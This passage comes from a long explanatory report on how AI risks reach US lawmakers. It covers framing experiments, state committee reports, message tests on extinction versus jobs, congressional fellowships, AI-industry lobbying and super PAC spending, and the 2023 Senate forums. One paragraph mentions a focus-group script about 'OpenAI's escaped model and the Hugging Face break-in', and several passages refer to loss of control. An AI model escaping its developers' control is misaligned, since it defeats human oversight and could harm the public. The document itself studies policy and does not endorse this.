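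He offered three tentative explanations for why ethical statements led to so few specific proposals. Some remedies, such as redistributive taxes, went beyond what American policymakers would accept. Some problems lacked a technical method for addressing them, whereas privacy and some kinds of bias seemed to have one. Agencies also narrowed broad goals to fit their own powers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, can deal with self-driving car safety but has no tools to address inequality.

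The study is limited because one person did all the coding and the documents all predate ChatGPT. The documents also came mostly from the executive branch, so they show little about how members of Congress argued.

### What state committees wrote

A later study of the states, *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), found the same preference for benefits. It examined reports published by AI committees in 18 states, mostly between 2023 and 2025. These committees study AI and recommend policy to legislators and governors. Fifteen of the 18 gave responsible governance as a reason for their work, and 11 gave economic growth.

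The researchers scored how fully each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, giving zero for no discussion, one for a passing mention and two for substantial treatment. For government services, the 18 reports' scores totalled 30 out of a possible 36 on benefits and 21 on risks. For health, the totals were 23 on benefits and 17 on risks. No report mentioned any risk in agriculture.

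The paper then compares the risks in the state reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue compiled from 65 documents. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in similar shares of the state reports (61%) and the catalogue's sources (70%). The states paid more attention to systems that perform worse for some groups (50% against 17%). But 48% of the sources mentioned AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones, and no state report did. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 57% of the sources but only 13% or 16% of the state reports (the paper gives both figures). The comparison is somewhat unfair to the states, since works written to classify risks naturally list more of them.

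Discrimination had therefore reached the states' agendas, while loss of control had not, but the framing of discrimination limited the remedies the committees proposed. Migineishvili and colleagues argue that the reports treated harms as individual rather than systemic. To address algorithmic bias, committees typically recommended assessing the model for risk. That makes sense if one faulty model is the cause, but it helps much less if the model accurately reflects unequal policing or housing, because a better model would still serve the same system. The committees seldom considered refusing to use AI at all.

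Membership may partly explain this. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry, and three represented civic groups. Many recommendations were also vague, calling for more study or for protection against "misuse" without defining it. The most common recommendation was to teach people about AI, which puts much of the burden of avoiding harm on the public.

### An experiment on state legislators

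Official documents show which frames officials used, but not whether a different frame would have interested them. Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested this in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, covering every state legislator. Each office received one of six messages at random and an invitation to a webinar on AI that December.

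The six messages combined three kinds of content with two frames. Some offices got a story, some got expert information with a fact sheet, and the control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each message emphasised either ethical and social implications or economic and technological competition. The stories covered subjects such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error and growing competition between the US and China. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether an office clicked on the material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

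Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 10% of offices in the control group had engaged, for example, the rates would be 12.8% for expert information and 13.4% for stories.

The ethical frame engaged legislators as much as the economic one did, regardless of party. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, as did states with less experience of AI policy. The weaker response from legislatures with fewer resources is a problem for anyone who hopes to inform lawmakers by email, because those legislatures probably need the information most.

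The experiment is good evidence about the first step onto an agenda. Messages were assigned at random, so differences between the offices cannot easily explain the results, and real legislative offices made the choices during their ordinary work. The results count against the idea that legislators will open a message about AI only if it promises growth or warns about China.

The experiment measured clicks and webinar sign-ups, but not whether anyone changed their mind, sponsored a bill or voted differently. An aide may have clicked without the legislator ever seeing the page, and someone who signed up for a webinar may have been looking for arguments against regulation. Because the messages went out separately, the experiment could not test which frame would prevail if both competed for the same hearing. It also did not test a message about extinction or loss of control, so the equal result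 applies only to the ethics and economics messages.

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, measured something closer to a decision, using field experiments to study how information affects legislators' positions on bills. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes meeting about 75 members of a southern state legislature and briefing each of them on four bills, picked at random from 16 on the agenda. Engagement does not always lead to support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) studied the stories that advocates tell state legislators about early childcare, and reported that such messaging can undermine support for the policies.

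If state legislators were as open to ethics as to economics, lack of interest does not explain why ethics is weak in the federal documents. Schiff's three explanations all concern the later step of turning a problem into a proposal. An ethical frame may get a legislator to click but still fail because nobody has offered a remedy that a committee or agency can use.

### Whether extinction messages mobilise the public

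Many campaigners want to reach lawmakers through voters, and some of those most worried about extinction have concluded that they should talk to voters about something else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, and their argument is about tactics. Two of the four are from the Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public concern about AI risk.

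The paper gives three psychological reasons to expect extinction messages to fail. People avoid reminders of death and may defend themselves by dismissing the message. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They also engage more with information that relates to their own lives, which a machine takeover does not. The paper acknowledges that it takes these ideas from other subjects and has no direct experimental evidence that they explain reactions to AI.

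The direct evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and chose which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and which least likely. Messages about jobs did best. Those about children also did well and had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons did modestly well, and those about existential risk came last.

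The weapons result matters because AI-assisted mass killing is also a catastrophic risk. The weapons theme appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The survey is therefore evidence against leading with extinction, and weaker evidence against talking about catastrophe in general. Existential risk came fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups, so the abstract overstates the result by calling existential risk the worst theme in every demographic group.

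The method, maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages. This helps a campaign that can use only one slogan, but it only ranks the messages against each other. The theme in last place might still persuade people who hear it alone, and the theme in first place might lead hardly anyone to act. Three messages per theme is also a small sample of what a campaigner could say. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's score. Without it, the theme averaged about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often.

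Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the warnings and summits of 2023, then rose in August 2025 with news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had been using a chatbot. The timing fits their argument, though they concede that search data are volatile and a poor guide to lasting political action. It is less clear how public concern about loss of control has changed. They describe it as steady at around 60%, while *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports, from Seismic's own survey, that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

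A larger British experiment supports them on extinction. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harm scored 100 on the Lab's index, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Across all groups, over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab had emphasized measuring such actions as well as intentions.

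Extinction came last in both tests, but jobs came first in the American survey and well behind the environment in the British one. Besides the difference in country, the American survey had no environmental theme and asked people to compare messages, whereas the British participants read about one harm at length. Campaigners can rely more on extinction's low ranking than on any claim about which message is best.

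Protests seem to follow the same pattern. The essay compares the roughly 300 people who attended PauseAI's largest demonstration, in London in February 2026, with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march, and the petitioners opposed a building near their homes, which is easier to stop than a technology.

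Some critics of AI regulation have also noticed this research. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* welcomes the finding that the extinction argument has largely failed, and warns that campaigners will now switch to messages about warfare and the environment because they work better. The complaint has some force, since a message can mobilise people by frightening them without accurately conveying the size of a harm.

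Other studies have found that people do respond to catastrophic messages. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if it develops unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least changed their estimates most. In a small pilot by Wilson, participants read about catastrophic AI risks for an average of three minutes. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Neither result shows that the message would work on a general audience. People who go to a talk on extinction are unusually interested in the subject, as their starting estimate of 50% suggests, and the pilot measured only what participants said about their own change of mind.

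These results are compatible with the message tests, because people can believe a risk is real without acting on it. Someone may leave a lecture convinced that AI could end humanity but have no idea what to ask a representative for. The low scores also do not show whether talk of extinction makes people care less about other harms, a question Hoes and Gilardi tested separately.

Messages about catastrophic AI risk may be more effective when they cite real incidents. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which people recorded their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced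 the warnings with the story of OpenAI's escaped model and the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the future dangers now seemed plausible to them.

Focus groups are too small and too dependent on discussion to measure an effect. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including by acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction. Still, the finding suggests that the 2025 message tests may have measured resistance to hypothetical dangers more than resistance to catastrophe itself.

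The participants also supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, a means of shutting AI down in a crisis and tighter controls on chip exports. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than the general idea of "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the US did, though most of them favoured a binding international agreement. An opposing script that promised great gains in health, food and prosperity did badly, so this frame, which dominated the federal documents, may be much less persuasive to voters than to officials.

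Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to general measures, such as testing before release, independent audits and liability, which could also reduce catastrophic risk. Concern about jobs may be especially likely to influence legislators, since Schiff found that public discussion affected them only when it dealt with AI's economic side. But a frame that mobilises people also points lawmakers to a particular remedy. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign about children could end with age restrictions or parental controls for chatbots. A legislature that passed those would have answered the public's complaint without requiring anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

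## Who brings AI risks to lawmakers

Public anger about chatbots could lead to parental controls or to compulsory testing, depending partly on who brings lawmakers a workable proposal. Political scientists use the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people and groups who work to get a problem, and the remedy they prefer, onto the agenda. In AI policy, they include the companies that build the models, charities that worry about catastrophe, civil rights and consumer groups, and unions.

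### What outsiders offer a busy office

Congress had an in-house think tank, the Office of Technology Assessment, that lawmakers could consult about frightening new technologies until Newt Gingrich's Republican majority closed it in 1995 (Moran, *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, 2026). Members have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, according to a count by the American Action Forum, a think tank, cited in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). An aide who covers several other subjects can't assess many of those bills alone, and outsiders offer to help.

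Some groups offer policymakers analysis. In October 2023 Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, told an internal meeting that RAND's work had "informed new export controls" and an action the White House was about to take, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Other groups draft legislation. Public Citizen, a consumer group, wrote a model law on election deepfakes for state legislators to adapt. In California, where outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Starting from a group's draft saves a legislator weeks of work, but the draft comes with the group's definition of the problem.

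Groups concerned with near-term harms can also call on people who have suffered them. Robert Williams told a House subcommittee in 2021 how facial recognition had led to his arrest in Detroit, and the American Civil Liberties Union represented him in a lawsuit against the city. Adam Raine's father testified in the Senate in 2025. People worried about extinction have no victims to call on, so they have relied more on scientists and company insiders.

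Unions have members in many districts and can bargain with employers as well as lobby. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike in 2023, partly over digital copies of performers, and then backed two California laws that restrict such copies. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, have pushed for laws that would require a person in the cab of a self-driving truck.

Companies have far more lobbyists than any of these groups. According to a count cited in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. That year, senior members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI with industry.

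### Whether lawmakers follow the public

Lawmakers may respond to what the public is talking about. Schiff tested this by comparing congressional tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 4.9 million public tweets carrying the hashtag #AI. When public tweets in a week rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually varied), members of Congress posted about 1.5 more AI tweets than their weekly average of 6.7, an increase of 22%. A comparable rise in *New York Times* coverage went with an increase of 13%. Influence in the other direction was slight, as a rise in congressional tweets went with only 2.4% more tweets from the public.

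For tweets about innovation, the public's apparent effect on Congress was 20%, close to the overall figure. It was 13% for ethics, which was not statistically significant, and under 4% for competition with other countries. His conclusion that only economic discussion influences Congress is a little strong, because the estimates for ethics and innovation are uncertain and the gap between them could be due to chance. The study still counts against his hypothesis that the public would have a special influence on ethics.

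Over those three years, the share of AI tweets by members of Congress that discussed ethics grew from almost none to about half, while the share of public tweets that did so rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Somebody other than the people tweeting about AI was probably bringing the subject to Congress. Schiff suggests that elites and the public differ, with academics and civil society groups more focused on ethics than the average user of the hashtag.

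People who tweet with #AI don't represent voters as a whole, and many are likely to work in technology. Schiff also warns that outside events could have influenced both the public and Congress, so his results can't prove that one influenced the other. AI was still a minor subject for most members of Congress at the time.

State legislators seem to take cues from their constituents and Congress. For *Bottom Up?* (2026), Andreu Casas and colleagues collected more than 122 million tweets sent in 2018 and 2021 by state and national politicians, news outlets and members of the public. They trained software to sort the tweets by topic, then checked whose attention shifted first. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that state lawmakers consistently responded to the public in their state, especially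 to partisans who follow state politics closely. They also responded to members of Congress and, to a lesser extent, local media. Neither presidents nor national news outlets had a substantial effect.

The study covers policy topics in general, and attention to AI may behave differently. If the pattern holds for AI, a concern that gets a lot of attention in Congress can spread to state legislatures even when Congress passes nothing. A national television campaign about AI would also influence a state legislator less than a few hundred engaged voters in the state would.

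### Fellows in congressional offices

A group can also place people in the offices that write bills. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year posts in government and think tanks.

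*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) recounts that the fellows were well placed. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running the Senate's inquiry into AI, and his three main allies on the subject, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing for AI, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees and in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allowed the arrangement. Critics cited by Politico said that the network was steering Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to the industry, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017.

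Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the organization "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered more fully in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon takes no policy positions, that fellows and their hosts choose each other and decide what to work on, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policies. Some fellows worked on near-term concerns, such as auditing AI tools for equity. He added that former employees of AI companies are sometimes the companies' harshest critics.

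If Zwetsloot is right, donors did not instruct fellows. They could still have had an effect through selection, because a programme for people who want to work on AI and biotechnology policy will attract many who think those technologies are dangerous. A senator with no technical staff has little reason to turn down a free expert, whichever risks that expert worries about most. The Washington Examiner cites a source close to Horizon who said fellows' views vary widely, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

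Horizon looks less financially independent than its director, Zwetsloot, suggested. Open Philanthropy (2022) recorded a grant of $2,869,940 for the first class of fellows, and Zwetsloot said Open Philanthropy would become one of several funders. But Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation.

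There is little evidence that fellows changed a law. By the Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. One worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced the GAIN AI Act to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. His office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the fellowships a conflict of interest in which the AI industry gets its own staff into Congress. Banks's bill would help American AI developers get chips but restrict chipmakers' foreign sales, so it only partly fits that description.

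Horizon is one of several organisations that train or supply congressional staff. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 technologists who joined House and Senate offices in 2026, and the R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* offers staff a six-week course with a free-market perspective. Some lawmakers have wanted closer supervision of these arrangements, and one AI bill published by the Senate Commerce Committee has a section on certifying and auditing temporary fellows.

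### What experts told Wei and colleagues

AI companies exert much of their influence in private, so Wei and colleagues interviewed people who could observe it. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans who worked in Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

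They studied regulatory capture, which they define as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, successful lobbying for a law that serves the public is not capture. The table shows the number of interviews in which interviewees identified each of seven channels of influence as important in AI policy.

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
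|---|---:|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Control over information about AI systems | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

As examples of agenda-setting, the experts described companies giving officials reasons not to regulate. Companies said the US had to win a race with China, safety rules would hold back innovation, or open-source models were driving growth. They also influenced which uses of AI officials thought about. An AI ethics researcher complained that police, military and surveillance uses were ignored because of the focus on generating text and images. Several experts thought voluntary measures, such as Anthropic's policy of matching safeguards to a model's capabilities, could become the template for a law.

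A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details because it gives them an advantage. The staffer compared an official who debates them on those details to a civilian arguing with the military about its own statistics. A British policy expert added that technical discussions can exclude groups that have a stake in the outcome but no engineers.

Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, but most feared a weak law or none at all. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, and they prompted interviewees with a list of channels, so the counts are a better guide to which channels worried experts than to which ones work. The low figure for donations is also out of date, because the interviews took place before AI companies' executives and investors began spending heavily on elections.

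### Lobbying and election spending

According to POGO, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Older technology companies still spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

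These totals do not measure how hard companies are pushing against regulation, because companies want different things. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, puts lobbying spending in the first half of 2026 at $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI. Anthropic spent more, but it supports stronger safeguards than most of the industry does. The disclosed totals also include work on data centres, chip exports and government contracts, and exclude most spending on research grants, events and public relations.

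Election money shows the division more clearly. Most of it goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two rival networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans:

- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors.
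- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. The company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not go towards elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count by the writer Molly White, which Stan cites. That is about 2% of the $3.69 billion in outside spending that Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) reports for all congressional races. AI companies and leading figures in the industry gave over $180 million, including money for nonprofits that don't have to name their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

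A single primary took a large part of the spending. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's figures. Sledge puts the two groups' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination still went to an advocate of regulation. Even so, legislators elsewhere could see that writing a law like his might bring heavy spending against them.

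Both networks were more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI. Spending on candidates who are sure to win also makes sense for a group that mainly wants them to listen to it once they are in office.

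Public First's spending for Bores shows that some campaign money supports AI regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But the money for safeguards comes largely from an AI company and people connected to it, and no group focused on discrimination has a budget close to either network's. If campaign money affects which AI risks members take seriously, it favours the frontier-model concerns that the two networks disagree about.

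### Whether extinction talk serves the companies

Many people suspect that AI companies warn about extinction for commercial reasons. Some think the warnings postpone rules on products already on sale by keeping lawmakers busy with a distant danger. Others think large companies want strict rules because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. The economist George Stigler provided the theory behind this second suspicion in 1971, when he wrote that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026).

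When a bill appears, a company that only wants delay will resist binding rules even though it supports regulation in general, whereas one that wants to shut out rivals will push for binding rules, preferably those that are most expensive to comply with.

OpenAI's record looks more like an attempt to delay regulation. In 2022 it urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as inherently high-risk under the AI Act. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that he favoured a licensing agency for the most capable models. But the company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. Wei and colleagues report that many companies are likewise much less supportive of regulation in private than in public. Experts they interviewed described attempts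 to weaken the AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing-power threshold above which a model counts as advanced.

SB 1047, however, was a bill about catastrophes, and OpenAI opposed it. If OpenAI had been using extinction to divert lawmakers from discrimination or child safety, supporting the bill would have been a natural way to do it. Its opposition suggests that it disliked costly rules of any kind. Anthropic, by contrast, asked for changes to the bill and, after legislators made some of them, said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

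There is less support for the idea that companies want to shut out rivals. Only three of the 17 experts interviewed discussed whether companies use regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet made their products a commercial success, so they had no market to protect. The other said that training runs costing a billion dollars already kept small companies out. The first reason is weaker now, since by September 2026 OpenAI was discussing when to sell shares to the public. The second is still reasonable. Rules that apply only to the most expensive models also don't affect most small companies, though they could burden a well-funded newcomer.

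Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors who accuse others of regulatory capture, including Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders later helped fund Leading the Future. An investor who opposes all regulation of AI models gains if lawmakers believe that safety rules are a trick by the market leaders. One expert also described executives playing down the danger by telling officials that engineers who really understand AI are not worried.

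The charge returned in a new form in September 2026, when staff at leading AI companies issued a wave of warnings. Amodei published an essay saying the industry should slow down and suggested that the largest companies be allowed to coordinate. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) called this "cartelization" in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in *The American Prospect*. They pointed to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up their own standards body, and said the companies' heavy spending could be the real reason they wanted a slowdown. They thought lawmakers should use existing laws instead of panicking. In *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?*, Dayen (2026) developed the financial argument a day later. From the right, Carney (2026) argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that the companies had no need to capture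 the regulations because they had created them.

This argument is economically plausible. Each company has to keep buying chips and data centres because it would fall behind its rivals if it stopped alone. If they all agreed to stop, each would save the money and keep its position. Antitrust law ordinarily blocks such agreements, but a government-approved slowdown could remove that obstacle. Unlike the older versions, this one explains why a company might sincerely want a binding limit on its own work.

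It is much weaker evidence about motive. A company that feared a catastrophe would also want its rivals to stop at the same time, because a less careful one might otherwise take the lead. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year because of the safety situation, which is an odd choice for a company short of money, unless it expected investors to offer a low price. The warnings also came from individuals whose interests may differ from the company's, including Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher. Even a self-interested warning can be accurate, so lawmakers still have to assess the danger on other evidence.

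The companies also propose milder measures than many people worried about extinction want. When Amodei proposed a law to slow the development of advanced AI, safety experts objected that it would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, with a pause in advanced development until federal safeguards are in place. Their bill would stop the work on which OpenAI and Anthropic have staked their businesses. Companies may benefit from some talk of extinction, but they don't control what remedies others propose in response.

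## What Congress did about AI in 2023

In 2023 companies, scientists, unions and civil rights groups took proposals on AI to the US Senate, some to protect against catastrophe and others to address present harms. By the end of 2024 Congress had passed no broad law for either purpose. If the two concerns compete for lawmakers' time, the effects should show in what senators scheduled, drafted and dropped over those two years.

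### From ChatGPT to the Senate

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that could write fluently on almost any subject, on 30 November 2022. *Roundup of Federal Legislative Proposals that Pertain to Generative AI* (Lenhart, 2023) compares bills from the Congress that ended in January 2023 with bills from the one that followed. The earlier bills dealt with harms from data in general, such as privacy violations, discrimination and market power, and applied to search engines as well as AI tools. In the new Congress, members began to frame AI's dangers as near-term or existential. Lenhart, a former House technology adviser, thinks ChatGPT and the debate around it made lawmakers feel they had to address speculative risks too.

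In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies refused, the letter asked governments to impose the pause. Signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and by December there were nearly 34,000 signatures (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*). The letter warned of losing control of civilisation, but it also asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take over all the jobs.

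On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* reports that top executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic signed it, as did Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a computer science degree. The statement proposed no remedy, so people who wanted very different laws could all sign it.

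The year's best-known hearing on AI took place two weeks before that statement, on 16 May, in the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording in which software imitated his voice. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry, also wanted an agency, with safety reviews before companies released a product widely. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself.

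Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". The senators worried mainly about more immediate problems, which Chamber of Progress' *Senate hearing with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman focuses on generative chatbots* lists as deepfakes, misinformation, copyright and job loss. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, doubted that Congress could handle fast-changing technology. "We are not designed for that," he said, according to Akin Gump's *Congressional AI Hearing Summaries* (2023).

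In June Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced his SAFE Innovation Framework. SAFE stood for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability, and innovation was the fifth principle. The framework listed topics for future bills and created no duties. Schumer said that ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI. He promised a series of "Insight Forums" that would do "years of work in a matter of months", as APS's *Congress Scrambles to Steer AI Development* reported. The Republican speaker of the House, Kevin McCarthy, announced no matching plan.

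Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a more specific proposal in September. Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), a law firm's review, describes its main parts. An independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models or models for certain high-risk uses. Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, would not block lawsuits over AI-generated content. The plan also included export controls, public reports of AI failures and strict limits on generative AI for children. It therefore addressed both near-term harms and catastrophic risk, and the senators had prepared it through ordinary hearings.

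In the House, Lieu and two colleagues, one of them a Republican, introduced a bill that would have set up a 20-member commission to recommend how to regulate AI. By the autumn, Congress had three broad plans from three groups of members, and Covington saw no consensus on substance or process.

### Nine closed forums

Schumer held the forums between September and December with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators whose offices had each taken an AI fellow from the Horizon Institute. The press could not attend, and at the first forum senators could not ask questions. Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for technology companies a "terrible precedent". The table uses Miller's lists of speakers. Its last column shows which concern was closest to each forum's subject.

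| Date in 2023 | Subject | Speakers | Main concern |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 13 September | Opening forum | 22 | Mixed |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | Benefits of AI |
| 1 November | The workforce | 15 | Near-term harms |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 | Near-term harms |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | Near-term harms |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | Near-term harms |
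| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | Near-term harms |
| 6 December | Risk and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | Catastrophic risk |
| 6 December | National security | 21 | Competition with China, defence |

Five of the nine forums were mainly about near-term harms, and one, the doomsday forum, was about catastrophe. The five had 84 of the 165 speaking places, and the doomsday forum had 17. Senators' attendance shows a similar preference. More than 65 came to the opening forum, where the speakers included Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. Only two senators besides the hosts came to the doomsday forum, while five came to the one on national security the same day. The forums on elections and privacy had eleven in total. Miller counted anyone who came for part of a session, so these figures are weak evidence of how closely senators listened.

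Speakers had little time even when a forum covered a single subject. The forum on high-impact uses gave 16 speakers two hours, an average of seven and a half minutes each. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more about discrimination in lending but ran out of time. Bank representatives had talked about the benefits of AI, and several people in the room told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had spoken at length. Discussion of extinction did not reduce Harrison's time, since it had its own forum a month later.

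Schumer opened the doomsday forum by giving each speaker 30 seconds to state a "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and a "p(hope)". Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on loss of control, put his p(doom) in double digits, but thought the exact figure mattered little because every number people discuss is unacceptably high. Russell rejected the question because the outcome, unlike the weather, depends on what people decide. He also noticed that almost all the speakers who answered zero had a financial interest in AI. That is one participant's impression, but it does not fit the suspicion that the whole industry promotes talk of extinction to distract lawmakers.

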